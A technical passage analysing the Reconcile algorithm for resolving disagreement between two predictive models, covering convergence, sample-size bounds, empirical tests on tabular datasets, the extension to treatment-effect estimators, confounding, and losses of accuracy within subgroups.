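It is unclear how many rounds Reconcile can take in the worst case. There seems to be no published lower limit, meaning a pair of models that provably forces it to take many rounds. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) proves lower limits for a related algorithm that makes a model multicalibrated. To reduce calibration error to e, that algorithm needs on the order of 1/e² rounds for a smoothed version of the goal and 1/e³ for the full version, which matches its upper limits up to constant factors. These lower limits apply only to that algorithm, so they do not show that Reconcile can take as many rounds as its own upper limit allows.

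Research on a related method suggests that convergence can be much faster in ordinary cases than in the worst case. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure that corrects a model by adding many small models to it. The paper proves that over T rounds the smallest update shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, up to a constant. The patch identity gives the same rate for Reconcile. Apart from rounding, the values of share × gap² over a run add up to at most B₁ + B₂, so the smallest of T values is at most (B₁ + B₂)/T, and its square root shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, up to a constant. For squared error, the paper proves much faster convergence if the small models meet certain smoothness conditions, with the remaining distance shrinking by a constant factor each round. A similar result for Reconcile would explain its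 short runs better than the present theorem does, but it would need assumptions about how the two models' differences vary.

### What the accuracy guarantee leaves out

The theorem concerns the average squared error on the validation data used to compute the patches. On new cases, sampling error can reduce the gain, and error can rise for some groups while the average falls. Other common measures of accuracy can get worse even on the validation data.

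One of them is the share of correct yes-or-no answers. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* gives a counterexample with two equally common kinds of case, the first of which never has the outcome while the second always does. In one version, model 1 predicts 0.35 and 0.05 for the two kinds, and model 2 predicts 0.65 and 0.35. Model 2's average prediction matches the outcome rate of 0.5, so Reconcile raises model 1's predictions by 0.3, which makes the models identical. Model 1's Brier score falls from 0.5125 to 0.4225. But with a cut-off of 0.5, its share of correct answers drops from half to none, because it was right about the first kind of case and is now wrong about both. Both models are very inaccurate, and the example shows only that the theorem cannot rule out such a loss.

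A patch can also worsen the ranking of cases. Suppose a part has two equal halves with outcome rates of 0.5 and 0.6, and model 1 predicts 0.9 for the first half and 0.6 for the second. The average prediction is 0.75 and the average outcome is 0.55, so a patch lowers both predictions by 0.2, to 0.7 and 0.4. This reduces the Brier score. But suppose model 1 predicts 0.5 for cases outside the part, and half of those have the outcome. Model 1 correctly ranked the second half of the part above those cases before the patch, but ranks it below them afterwards. A lender that approves a fixed number of the safest applicants would care more about this ordering than about the Brier score.

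Log loss, which many developers use to train classifiers, penalises a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The penalty is infinite if the prediction was 0 and the outcome occurs. A clipped patch can produce a prediction of 0, as it did for the lower prediction in the earlier example, where the predictions were 0.3 and 0.9 and the outcome rate was 0.2. If anyone in the half given that prediction has the outcome, the model's log loss becomes infinite, even though its Brier score has fallen. Keeping predictions slightly away from 0 and 1 would prevent the infinite penalty but would not guarantee that log loss falls.

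## How much data is needed for the result to hold on new cases

A lender needs the corrected models to work on next year's applicants as well as on the validation data. Roth and colleagues prove that the models behave almost the same on the whole population as on the validation set, provided that the set is large, drawn at random from that population and not used to build either model.

### Why the validation set must be fresh

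A model that has memorised its training labels looks perfect on them. Suppose every applicant has a 0.5 probability of default, and model 2 correctly predicts 0.5 for everyone. Model 1 copies the outcome of the most similar past applicant. On its training data, each applicant is their own closest match, so model 1 predicts 1 for everyone who defaulted and 0 for everyone who repaid, which gives it a Brier score of 0 on that data.

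If the lender runs Reconcile on those training data, model 1's average prediction matches the outcome rate on every group, so all the patches go to model 2. The patches raise model 2's prediction from 0.5 to 1 where model 1 is higher, because everyone there defaulted, and lower it to 0 where model 1 is lower, because nobody there did. After two rounds, model 2 makes the same predictions as model 1. Model 1 does no better than a coin flip on new applicants, so model 2's Brier score on them doubles from 0.25 to 0.5.

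The result reverses on fresh data. Applicants default half the time whether model 1 gives them a 1 or a 0. Two patches change model 1's predictions to 0.5 and leave model 2 unchanged.

Cases that a developer used to tune a model or choose between versions of it are not fresh either, because the choice favours whichever version happened to fit them. The sample also has to represent the people the lender will score. Roth and colleagues note that otherwise, two models that agree on 99% of the sampled distribution may still disagree about many of those people.

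### Counting the possible corrections

Reconcile chooses its patches by looking at the same cases on which it then measures the disagreement. For two models fixed in advance, a sample would be a fair test. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, covers that situation. The probability that the disagreement mass in a sample of n cases differs from the population's by η or more is at most

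2 exp(−2η²n).

With 1,000 cases and η = 0.05, this is about 1.3%. But the corrected models depend on the sample, so the inequality does not apply to them directly.

Roth and colleagues get around this by listing every pair of models that Reconcile could produce from the two originals. Rounding keeps this list finite. At ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, there are two models, two parts and m + 1 = 46 grid values to choose from, so each round has 2 × 2 × 46 = 184 options. The original models and the list of patches determine the corrected models. Since a Brier score is at most 1, a run has at most 32/(αε²) rounds, here 16,000. The number of possible outputs, which they call |C|, is therefore at most 184 to the power 16,001, a number with more than 36,000 digits.

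The last step is a union bound: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their probabilities. The sample therefore misrepresents some pair on the list with probability at most 2|C| exp(−2η²n). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of failure that the user accepts, and solving for η gives

η = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the disagreement mass in the population is then below α + η. Only the logarithm of the list's size, about 83,000, enters the formula, which limits the effect of the list's size.

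The number of cases needed does not depend on how the original models work. A guarantee for ordinary training usually has to cover every model the developer might have fitted, so it weakens as the class of models grows. Here the two models already exist when the fresh data arrive, so the guarantee has to cover only patched versions of them. A rule based on one question and a network with a billion parameters therefore need the same number of cases. Roth and colleagues add that the bound would not change even if each person's record included the position of every molecule in their body.

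The logarithm of |C| grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, which contributes a factor of 1/(αε²). Asking for η = α, so that the final mass is below 2α, contributes another 1/α². Roth and colleagues therefore put the number of cases needed on the order of

log(1/δ)/(α³ε²),

ignoring logarithms of α and ε. They call this "remarkably small", because estimating the outcome rate to within ε in a single group with share α already takes about log(1/δ)/(αε²) cases. The extra factor of 1/α² is 400 at α = 0.05.

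### What the bound requires in practice

In the theorem itself, Roth and colleagues use a simpler and looser expression for the added error:

√( (32/(αε²) + 1) × ln(8(m + 1)/δ) / n ).

With δ = 0.05, this term falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 142,000. With fewer cases, the theorem does not limit the disagreement mass, since no share can exceed 1. Getting the term below 0.05 takes about 57 million cases. An estimate based only on the order of magnitude, ignoring constants and hidden logarithms, would be 600,000. Roth and colleagues illustrate their aim with two models that agree to within one percentage point on 99% of people. For that level of agreement (ε = α = 0.01), getting the added error down to 0.01 would take about four trillion cases.

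Behzad and colleagues ran Reconcile on a fifth of each dataset. Their validation sets ranged from 200 German borrowers to almost 20,000 Florida residents from a census survey. Even for the largest set, the added error is 2.7, so the theorem guarantees nothing about new cases in any of these experiments.

The theorem gives a sufficient number of cases, so the corrections may still hold on new cases with less data. Much of that number comes from slack in the proof. The simplified expression drops a factor of two and multiplies the effect of δ by the number of rounds. Its slack is also enough to cover an omission, since shifts can be negative, which raises the number of options per round from 184 to 364. Limiting the models to Brier scores of at most 0.25 cuts the maximum number of rounds to 4,000.

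A much larger saving comes from using the actual length of the run. The proof splits the accepted risk δ equally among all possible histories, including those with thousands of rounds. Suppose instead that histories of length T share a risk of δ/((T + 1)(T + 2)). Over all lengths, these risks still add up to δ. For a run that stops after T rounds, the added error is then

η = √( (T ln 364 + ln(2(T + 1)(T + 2)/δ)) / (2n) ).

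| Version of the bound | Validation cases needed for η = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| As stated in the theorem | 57 million |
| Before the simplification, with negative shifts counted | 19 million |
| The same, with both Brier scores at most 0.25 | 4.7 million |
| For a run that stopped after seven rounds | 9,900 |
| For a run that stopped after two rounds | 3,600 |

None of Behzad and colleagues' runs took more than seven rounds, so their largest validation sets were big enough for a meaningful guarantee. Their smallest set, with 200 cases, was too small, since even a run of one round leaves an added error of 0.17.

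### Accuracy is more exposed than agreement

Patches never create disagreement, even on new cases, but a patch based on a fluke can make predictions less accurate.

The theorem is even weaker for the Brier score. Its added error falls below 1 only at about 350,000 cases. A lender would need about 22 trillion cases to bring it below 0.000125, the improvement that the proof guarantees for each patch. In general, this requirement grows like 1/(α³ε⁶), so "remarkably small" fairly describes only the data needed for agreement.

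If a correction misses the true gap between predictions and outcomes in one part of the population, the mean squared error rises by the square of the miss times that part's share of the population. When the predictions within a part are nearly equal, the variance of its measured outcome rate is at most 0.25 divided by the number of cases in the part. A smaller part gives a noisier estimate but affects fewer people, and the two effects cancel. Sampling error therefore adds at most about 0.25/n to the expected squared error for each part, whatever its size, where n is the total number of cases.

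With 200 validation cases, this added error is about 0.00125, a tenth of what each patch gained in the 100-person example. Patches with gains that large should help on average, even with so little data. The smallest gain the proof allows before rounding is 0.00025, and it would take about 1,000 cases for the added error to fall to that level. The true added error is probably somewhat higher, because Reconcile picks the largest of four measured scores, which tends to be an overestimate.

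A lender can also check the result on a separate test set. Measuring disagreement requires only predictions, so the test set can include recent applicants whose loan outcomes are not yet known. Because the corrected models are fixed before the test, Hoeffding's inequality applies directly, and about 740 cases are enough to estimate the disagreement mass to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If the models agree on all of 200 test cases, the mass is below 1.5% with the same confidence.

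Checking accuracy also requires outcomes. In the 100-person example, about 300 labelled test cases would put the expected improvement from the first patch two standard errors above zero. If the lender changes the patches after seeing the test results, the test set is no longer fresh. Reusing one dataset for many challenges requires a different procedure.

### Correcting each pair of predictions separately

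A lender could group applicants by the exact pair of predictions they receive and replace both predictions with the group's outcome rate, instead of patching whole parts of the disagreement region. Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019) call this algorithm Merge in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*. It produces a single model in one pass, and that model is cross-calibrated, meaning that its predictions match the outcome rate for every combination of the two original predictions. Feinberg and Stewart's test of two forecasters is based on the same property.

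At the invented bank, Merge finds all four true default rates. The prediction moves to 0.85 for applicants with the pair (0.7, 0.7), to 0.25 for those with (0.4, 0.4), and to 0.55 for all disputed applicants. The first two corrections fix errors that the models share, which Reconcile does not look for.

Garg and colleagues prove that if both original models are calibrated, the merged model is calibrated too and keeps the information in each of them. Among all applicants to whom the housing model gave 0.7, for instance, the merged predictions still average 0.7. Garg and colleagues also show that the Brier score improves by at least the square of what they call the refinement distance. This distance is computed by grouping applicants who get the same prediction from one model, measuring how far the other model's average prediction for each group is from that number, and averaging these differences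 over the population. People in new jobs get 0.7 from the job model and an average of 0.55 from the housing model, a difference of 0.15. The difference for people in old jobs is also 0.15, so the bank's score must improve by at least 0.15 squared, or 0.0225. It falls by exactly that amount, from 0.225 to 0.2025.

Real models give too many different predictions for this to work unchanged. Roth and colleagues suggest sorting each model's predictions into about 1/ε bands and ignoring any pair of bands that contains less than αε² of the population. There are about 1/ε² pairs, so the ignored ones hold a share of at most about α. Estimating the outcome rate to within ε takes about log(1/δ)/ε² cases in each remaining pair, and the smallest pair holds only αε² of the sample. The total is on the order of

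log(1/δ)/(αε⁴).

Ignoring constant factors, Reconcile needs (ε/α)² times as many cases as Merge. At ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, Merge needs a sixteenth as many cases as Reconcile, but at ε = 0.05 and α = 0.1, it needs four times as many. With constants included, the first setting has 25 pairs of bands, and Merge needs about 345 cases in the smallest pair to estimate every rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. This requires about 173,000 cases overall, compared with 57 million for Reconcile.

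But this comparison uses Reconcile's worst case, and Reconcile needs far less data when it stops after a few rounds. Merge also has to estimate many more averages. By the calculation above, sampling error can reduce the gain by up to 0.25/n for each pair of bands. With 25 pairs and 200 cases, the reduction could reach 0.031, more than the bank's whole gain from merging, while for two Reconcile patches it would be at most 0.0025. The bank's own models fill only four pairs. Roth and colleagues' version gives each party its own corrected model, and they point out that the two models might disagree on cases where the originals did not, so it lacks Reconcile's protection against new disagreement. The stronger correction makes most sense with a large validation set.

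### Recent results on sample size

There seems to be no published improvement on Roth and colleagues' bound, but *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (Collina, Lu and colleagues, 2026) settles the closely related question of how many cases it takes to build a multicalibrated model. The error, e, is the sum of the gaps between predictions and outcome rates within a group, weighted by how common each prediction is, for the group where that sum is largest. If the number of groups may grow as e shrinks, about 1/e³ cases are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can work with fewer. If the list of groups is fixed, about 1/e² cases are enough, because overlapping groups divide the population into a fixed number of cells and the model can predict each cell's average, an idea that Merge also relies on.

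By the same measure, the original patching algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues is guaranteed to work with on the order of 1/e⁷ examples. At e = 0.1 that is ten million, compared with 1,000 at the best possible rate, ignoring constants and logarithms. The amount of data used in proofs about patching can therefore be far more than the task requires, which makes it plausible that Reconcile's bound is also too high. But the new rates do not carry over to Reconcile, because they come from different algorithms and calibration on a list of groups is a different goal from agreement between two models.

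Predicting more properties of an outcome requires more data. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) gives a sample size that grows as about 1/e⁴ for predicting a mean together with the average distance from it, and 1/e⁵ for a mean, variance and skewness. This would matter to a lender that predicts the size of a loss and how uncertain it is, as well as the probability of default.

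The algorithm that Collina and colleagues use to reach 1/e³ draws each prediction at random from a distribution that depends on the applicant. This is a drawback for lending, because two applicants with identical records could get different probabilities from a method meant to make predictions less arbitrary. According to Noarov and Roth (2026), every predictor known to reach this rate before their work was randomised.

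## Results on real datasets, for classifiers and for treatment effects

Behzad and colleagues wrote the first implementation of Reconcile and ran it 4,517 times on pairs of models for seven prediction tasks. Every run ended within seven rounds, and in nearly all of them the two models' final predictions were within 0.2 of each other on every test case. They then adapted the algorithm to models that estimate the effect of a treatment. Those results are harder to interpret because nobody can observe a treatment's true effect on any one person.

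### How the classifier tests worked

The seven tasks come from five public datasets. Six have yes-or-no outcomes, and the crime task asks for a number.

| Dataset | What the models predict | Cases | Validation cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | about 9,800 |
| COMPAS | Release of a defendant on bail | about 10,000 | about 2,000 |
| Communities and Crime | A US community's violent crime rate | 1,994 | about 400 |
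| German Credit | Acceptance of a borrower | 1,000 | 200 |
| Census survey, Florida | Income above $50,000 | 98,925 | about 19,800 |
| Census survey, Florida | Same address a year earlier | 34,491 | about 6,900 |
| Census survey, Florida | Commute longer than 20 minutes | 88,071 | about 17,600 |

(The table gives the COMPAS task as Behzad and colleagues describe it. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* uses the same data to predict whether a defendant reoffends within two years.)

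Behzad and colleagues trained decision trees, nearest-neighbour models and logistic regressions (linear regressions for the crime rate) on 60% of each dataset. They computed the patches on another 20% and measured the results on the last 20%. They created disagreeing pairs by varying the type of model, the cases or the features. A pair qualified if its Brier scores were within 0.05 of each other and its predictions differed by more than 0.2 on at least 5% of cases. They then ran Reconcile with a tolerance of 0.2 and a target share of 5%.

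Each experiment was repeated 100 times, and the 4,517 runs all come from the same five datasets and three simple types of model, so they are much less varied than the total suggests.

### Rounds and accuracy

For the same pairs, the theorem's limits ranged from 344 to 5,256 rounds, with an average of about 2,800.

Those limits also indicate how accurate the models were at the start. With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, the limit is 8,000 times the sum of the two Brier scores, so the highest limit corresponds to a sum of 0.657. The two scores had to be within 0.05 of each other, so both models in that pair scored above 0.30, worse than the 0.25 of a model that always predicts 0.5. The lowest limit, 344, corresponds to a sum of 0.043, almost certainly on the crime task. Two scores that low always differ by less than 0.05, so the accuracy requirement excluded no pairs there.

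Overfitted decision trees may explain the poor scores. Behzad and colleagues used the software library scikit-learn, which by default lets a tree keep splitting until each branch contains only one outcome. Such a tree predicts 0 or 1 for almost everyone. Suppose it predicts 1 for a group of defendants, logistic regression predicts 0.4, and 40% of them reoffend. A single patch lowers the tree's prediction to 0.4 and cuts its average squared error on the group by 0.36. That is a large improvement, but a careful developer would have restricted or recalibrated the tree before comparing it with anything. If many of the pairs were like this, the tests show that Reconcile quickly repairs overconfident models, but they are weaker evidence of what it does for two well-built ones.

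Brier scores improved on every dataset, with the lowest, median and highest scores all falling. The final scores always met the theorem's accuracy bounds, but these are easy to meet because the theorem guarantees an improvement of only 0.000125 per patch, or less than 0.001 over seven patches. Behzad and colleagues plot the scores for the first model of each pair but do not state an average gain. They conclude that Reconcile increases the accuracy of both models, but this cannot be true of a run that ended after one round, because only one model had changed.

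Still, the improvement is informative because it was measured on separate test data. Patches based on a few hundred cases could easily have fitted chance patterns, but apparently they seldom did. Perhaps the gaps they corrected between predictions and outcomes were large compared with the sampling error.

### What "zero disagreement" means

In nearly all cases, the disagreement mass fell to zero, meaning that no two predictions for the same test case differed by more than 0.2. Behzad and colleagues describe such models as being in "complete agreement on all predictions", although smaller differences could remain.

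Finding zero disagreement is stronger evidence on a larger test set. At 95% confidence, it means disagreement in the population is at most 1.5% when the test set has 200 German borrowers, and at most about 0.015% when it has 19,785 Florida residents.

Reconcile usually reduced the disagreement mass to zero, which is a little surprising because it only has to get the mass below 5%. The wide tolerance (ε = 0.2) probably helps. Once a patch has moved one model's prediction to 0.5, it agrees with any prediction from 0.3 to 0.7 by the other model. At ε = 0.05 it would agree only with predictions from 0.45 to 0.55, so more cases would stay in dispute after each patch. The theorem's limit on the number of rounds would also be 16 times as high. Behzad and colleagues used ε = 0.2 in all their classifier tests, so their results don't show how many rounds Reconcile would take with a smaller tolerance.

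All of the data were tabular (rows of recorded features), rather than images or text. Behzad and colleagues point out that the procedure is the same for any kind of data. However, the number of rounds and the gain in accuracy depend on how the two sets of predictions differ, and two large neural networks may not differ in the same ways as a tree and a regression.

### Other versions and the nearest independent test

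Behzad and colleagues presented an earlier version of the study at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. It covered only the Adult, COMPAS and Communities and Crime datasets. The January 2025 version, which seems to be the latest, added the other datasets and the work on treatment effects. The code is public, and Behzad and colleagues say its repository contains their full results. No other team seems to have rerun the experiments.

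*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* comes closest to an independent test, applying its own variant of Reconcile to Adult, COMPAS and the Florida address and commuting tasks. It uses a stronger pool of models, including random forests, gradient boosting and small neural networks, and keeps the 25 with the lowest Brier scores on the validation set. It also uses a much stricter tolerance, counting two predictions as disagreeing if they differ by more than 0.05. The paper measures the share of test cases on which each pair of models disagrees, then averages over all pairs.

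| Task | Fall in disagreement at 0.05 | Fall in the average gap between the highest and lowest prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 99.7% | 84.6% |
| COMPAS | 99.8% | 89.6% |
| Florida, same address | 90.5% | 69.7% |
| Florida, commute | 96.1% | 76.9% |

These are relative changes, and the paper does not give the starting levels. If the models had initially disagreed on 40% of cases, a fall of 90.5% would leave them disagreeing on 3.8%. Disagreement can fall substantially under a strict tolerance, but it does not disappear.

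Part of the fall in disagreement comes from the method itself, however, because each shift gives half its weight to the original average of all 25 models. This would reduce disagreement even if the labels were random. The method's settings were also chosen partly by how much they reduced disagreement on the validation set. The results don't show how quickly the original algorithm converges, because the experiments allowed up to 200 iterations on some tasks, and each iteration corrected at least ten pairs.

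Reconcile's accuracy (the share of correct yes-or-no answers) was higher than that of a simple average of the models on three tasks and 0.7% lower on COMPAS. The result tables don't include the Brier score, which is the only measure that Reconcile's theorem covers.

### From outcomes to treatment effects

A school that is considering a new programme wants to know how much it would help each student, which is a different question from how likely each student is to do well. The effect on one student is the difference between two outcomes, one with the programme and one without it. Only one of them ever happens. Researchers therefore estimate the conditional average treatment effect, which is the average effect among people with the same recorded features x:

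τ(x) = average of Y(1) − Y(0) among people with features x,

where Y(1) is a person's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it.

Estimates of τ(x) can disagree even when estimates of the average effect are close. In *Assessing Treatment Effect Variation in Observational Studies* (Carvalho, Feller and colleagues, 2019), eight research teams analysed the same artificial data about a programme that teaches students that intelligence can grow. Their estimates of the average effect all lay between 0.25 and 0.27, close to the true value of 0.24. But half the teams found essentially no link between the effect and a school's past achievement, while the others found at least some sign of one.

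Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, proposed using Reconcile to settle such disagreements. They see them as another case of the reference class problem, since each estimator in effect compares a person with a different group. Their medical example comes from three scores for the risk of heart disease. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used. (These scores predict risk and not the effect of aspirin, so the example is about ordinary prediction, but its consequence is a different treatment.)

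Behzad and colleagues turned the proposal into an algorithm, ReconcileCATE. It splits the disagreement region into two parts, just as Reconcile does, but it compares the average estimated effect in a part with the difference between treated and untreated people there:

Δ = (average outcome of the treated − average outcome of the untreated) − average estimated effect.

Suppose one estimator predicts that a programme raises the pass rate of some students by ten percentage points, and another predicts two points. Among these students, 65% of those who took the programme passed, against 60% of those who did not. The difference is five points, so the first estimate is five points too high and the second is three too low. ReconcileCATE lowers the first estimate to five points, which leaves the two estimates three points apart.

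Behzad and colleagues extend the theorem to treatment effects, replacing the Brier score with the squared distance between estimated and true effects. Their inequality for accuracy is printed the wrong way round, although the proof supports the correct version. The theorem also assumes estimates between 0 and 1, even though a harmful treatment can have a negative effect. Neither error would be hard to fix, but a more serious problem is that the true effects are unknown, so a user cannot compute the error that reconciliation is supposed to reduce.

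### The Twins and National Study tests

Behzad and colleagues tested ReconcileCATE on two common benchmark datasets for effect estimators. They first fitted a causal tree, which splits people into subgroups with different estimated effects, and used each subgroup as one case. This gave 468 subgroups in the first dataset and 173 in the second. They then compared five kinds of estimator, including the T-learner and the S-learner. The T-learner fits one model to treated people and another to untreated people, then subtracts the second model's prediction from the first's. The S-learner fits a single model with treatment as a feature and measures how its predictions change when treatment is switched on or off.

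Each experiment used ε = 0.04 and α = 0.01 and was repeated 20 times. The runs took between 1 and 18 rounds, and disagreement fell to zero in nearly all of them. Errors fell in all cases, though sometimes only slightly.

At these settings, the theorem's limit on the number of rounds is a million times the sum of the two starting errors, compared with 8,000 times in the classifier tests. The multiplier is 125 times as large, yet the longest run grew only from 7 rounds to 18. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but the results suggest that stricter settings need not lengthen a run nearly as much as the theorem allows.

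The first dataset, Twins, covers same-sex twins born in the United States who each weighed less than 2 kg. The "treatment" is being the heavier twin, and the outcome is death within a year. *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models* (2017) describes 11,984 pairs, with death rates of 18.9% for the lighter twins and 16.4% for the heavier. Because both twins' outcomes are recorded, one twin's outcome can stand in for what would have happened to the other under the opposite treatment. *SurvHTE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for effect estimators, cautions that this is at best an approximation.

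A tolerance of four percentage points is very loose when the average effect is only 2.5. Two estimators would count as agreeing even if one gave no effect for any infant and the other gave the true average for all of them. The data are also noisy. *On Inductive Biases for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation* (2021) points out that a pair reveals an effect only if one twin dies and the other survives, so it sets aside half of the pairs for testing. Behzad and colleagues' 23,968 infants average about 51 per subgroup. If half are treated and the outcomes are independent, the difference in death rates within a subgroup has a standard error of about 11 points. Averaging over a patch of 25 subgroups brings that down to about two points, but a patch of three or four removes much less of the noise.

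The second dataset derives from the National Study of Learning Mindsets, a randomised trial of the programme about intelligence in 76 American high schools. Behzad and colleagues describe the trial, but they used the artificial version of the data that the eight teams analysed. They took it from *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* by Athey and Wager (2019), who were one of those teams. It contains 10,391 simulated students, or about 60 per subgroup. The tolerance makes more sense here because the true effects range from about 0.10 to 0.28, apart from random differences between schools, so agreement to within 0.04 is meaningful. If every subgroup counts equally, the target share of 1% allows at most one of the 173 to remain in dispute, so a result of zero is hardly stricter than the algorithm requires.

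Behzad and colleagues mention no separate test set for these experiments, so the fall in error may partly reflect patches that fit the noise in the same subgroups.

### When the treated differ from the untreated

The difference between treated and untreated people measures the effect of a treatment only if the two groups would otherwise have had the same outcomes. Suppose two estimators disagree about the effect of a programme on 200 students. Half have a 0.2 chance of passing and half a 0.8 chance, and the programme changes neither. But the stronger students are much more likely to sign up.

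| | Weaker half | Stronger half | Both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated students who pass | 4 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 68 of 100 |
| Untreated students who pass | 16 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 32 of 100 |
| Difference in pass rates | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

Pooling the two halves makes a useless programme appear to raise the pass rate by 36 points. This is confounding, because ability affects both who takes the programme and who passes.

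Now suppose that the first estimator correctly gives an effect of 0 for everyone, while the second gives 0.1. The first is further from the difference of 0.36, so ReconcileCATE raises it to 0.36. The two now differ by 0.26, and the next round raises the second to 0.36 as well. The estimators now agree, but both are badly wrong, and their squared errors have risen from 0 and 0.01 to about 0.13.

A shift lowers the squared error only if it is less than twice the true gap, so a patch does harm when more than half of the measured gap is bias. With ε = 0.04, a gap of 0.02 can trigger a patch, and a bias of just over 0.01 would make that patch harmful.

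Behzad and colleagues assume unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same recorded features, treatment is unrelated to what their outcomes would be with or without it. In the example, this holds within each half. But the assumption only justifies comparing people with the same features, and a part of the disagreement region mixes people with different features.

The paper contains two versions of the method. The algorithm in the main text takes the difference between treated and untreated people separately for each set of features and then averages the differences, which gives the correct answer of 0 here. The pseudocode in the appendix pools everyone in the part and gives 0.36. The experiments used subgroups as cases, so they were probably closer to the main text's version. If so, differences between subgroups would not bias the estimates, but confounding within a subgroup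 still could.

Twins is an easy test in this respect. The number of infants (23,968) is exactly twice the number of pairs (11,984), so the data appear to include both members of every pair. In any group of complete pairs, half of the infants are treated, and even the pooled difference is a fair comparison. The pooled difference is also fair in a randomised trial where everyone has the same chance of treatment.

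The National Study data are harder because the organisers, Carvalho and colleagues, deliberately built confounding into them. They removed treated students selectively, so that those who would have done well anyway were more likely to remain, which makes a simple comparison overstate the effect. Some of the eight teams reported that the programme worked better for students who expected to succeed. Those expectations had almost no relation to the true effects but strongly predicted who was treated, so the organisers suspect leftover confounding. ReconcileCATE could make the same mistake whenever its disagreement region mixes students with high and low expectations.

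Carvalho and colleagues also published the formula that generated the effects, so anyone could check whether ReconcileCATE moves estimates toward the true effects on these data or only toward each other. Behzad and colleagues do not report such a check.

### Correcting the comparison

One remedy uses the propensity score, e(x), which is the probability that a person with features x receives the treatment. Chang and colleagues describe an estimator that weights each treated person by 1/e(x) and each untreated person by 1/(1 − e(x)). In the example, a treated student from the weaker half counts five times and one from the stronger half 1.25 times. The weighted passes then total 4 × 5 + 64 × 1.25 = 100 out of 200 for treated students and also 100 out of 200 for untreated students, so the estimated effect is 0, as it should be. The published version of ReconcileCATE does not use these weights.

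The weights are only as good as the estimated propensity scores. Athey and Wager use a score for each person that combines them with a model of the outcome. If m(x) is the expected outcome for people with features x, W is 1 for the treated and 0 for the untreated, and τ̂(x) is a first estimate of the effect, the score is

Γ = τ̂(x) + (W − e(x)) / (e(x)(1 − e(x))) × (Y − m(x) − (W − e(x)) τ̂(x)).

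If the propensity scores are correct, the average of Γ among people with features x is exactly τ(x), even if the outcome model is wrong. An accurate outcome model can also make up for wrong propensity scores, so statisticians call the method doubly robust.

These scores would also repair the theorem. If Γ replaced the outcome in the original Reconcile algorithm, each unrounded patch would lower the average squared distance to Γ by share × Δ². The distance to the true effects would fall by the same amount, because the two distances differ only by the noise in Γ, which patches don't change. But the scores are noisier when e(x) is close to 0 or 1, because a few people then get very large weights, and the patches need more data. Behzad and colleagues hoped that reconciliation might also bring double robustness, through a known link with multiaccuracy, but they acknowledge that reconciliation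 tests too few groups for that.

Athey and Wager's results are mixed on how much adjusting for estimated propensity scores matters in practice. On the National Study data, they estimated essentially the same effects with and without the scores, probably because their method already accounted for students' expectations when predicting the outcome. In a separate simulation with 1,000 cases and no true effect, the estimate without the scores was 0.22 ± 0.14, which wrongly indicated an effect, while the estimate with them was 0.13 ± 0.15, which is compatible with zero.

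The grouping of students into schools mattered more. When Athey and Wager ignored it, the variance of their estimated effects rose almost sixfold, and most of the apparent differences between students turned out to be chance differences between schools. Reconcile's sample-size guarantee assumes independent cases, so a patch based on students from a few schools could fail in another school even if the comparison between treated and untreated students were fair.

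## What happens to accuracy in subgroups

Every patch lowers the Brier score of the model it changes, but the score is an average, so a group inside the patched part can lose accuracy while the part as a whole gains. Suppose a hospital has two risk models, model 1 fitted mostly to patients from a minority group and model 2 mostly to everyone else. The models disagree about a large set of patients. A fifth of the set belongs to the minority, and 60% of those minority patients have the outcome. The rest belong to the majority, and 30% of those majority patients have it. Model 1 gives everyone in the set a probability of 0.6 and model 2 gives everyone 0.3, so each model's prediction matches the outcome rate in one group.

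The outcome rate over the whole set is 0.36, so model 1 is too high by 0.24 and model 2 is too low by 0.06. Reconcile lowers model 1 to 0.36. The models now differ by 0.06, which counts as agreement at ε = 0.2. Model 1's average squared error falls by 0.24², or about 0.058, on the whole set but rises by the same amount on the minority. Before the patch, model 1 had the minority's risk right, and the disagreement showed that at least one model was wrong. Now both models underestimate that risk by at least 24 percentage points, and the error can't be detected by comparing their predictions.

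The formula for the effect of a shift s on a whole part also works for any group inside the part. Let Δ_G be the group's own gap, meaning its average outcome minus its average prediction. Then

fall in the group's squared error = 2sΔ_G − s².

The group's error rises if its own gap is less than half the shift or has the opposite sign. For the hospital's minority, the gap Δ_G was 0 before the patch, so the error rose by s².

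Ordinary training can also improve average accuracy without helping every group. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) uses artificial data in which the average outcome and the noise level depend on gender and ethnicity. Flexible models such as random forests often had a lower squared error than a simple linear model, but their bias within subgroups was not necessarily smaller.

The acceptance test in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* would not reject the hospital's patch, because the test uses only the Brier score across all the disputed cases combined. The paper reports no results by demographic group.

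### Two guarantees and their size

Behzad and colleagues treat a model as unfair to a minority if it predicts badly for that minority. The first of their two guarantees is that, over the whole population, both final models have a Brier score no more than 4ε + 3α above that of the better original model. This follows because neither model's overall error has risen, and the final models make nearly the same predictions on all but a share α of cases, so their errors must be close.

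The guarantee is correct but weak. The classifier tests use ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, which makes the margin 4ε + 3α equal to 0.95. Always predicting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25, so this margin rules out almost nothing. A tighter calculation helps only a little. Squared errors differ by at most 2ε when the two predictions are within the tolerance and by at most 1 otherwise, so the margin becomes 2ε + α, or 0.45.

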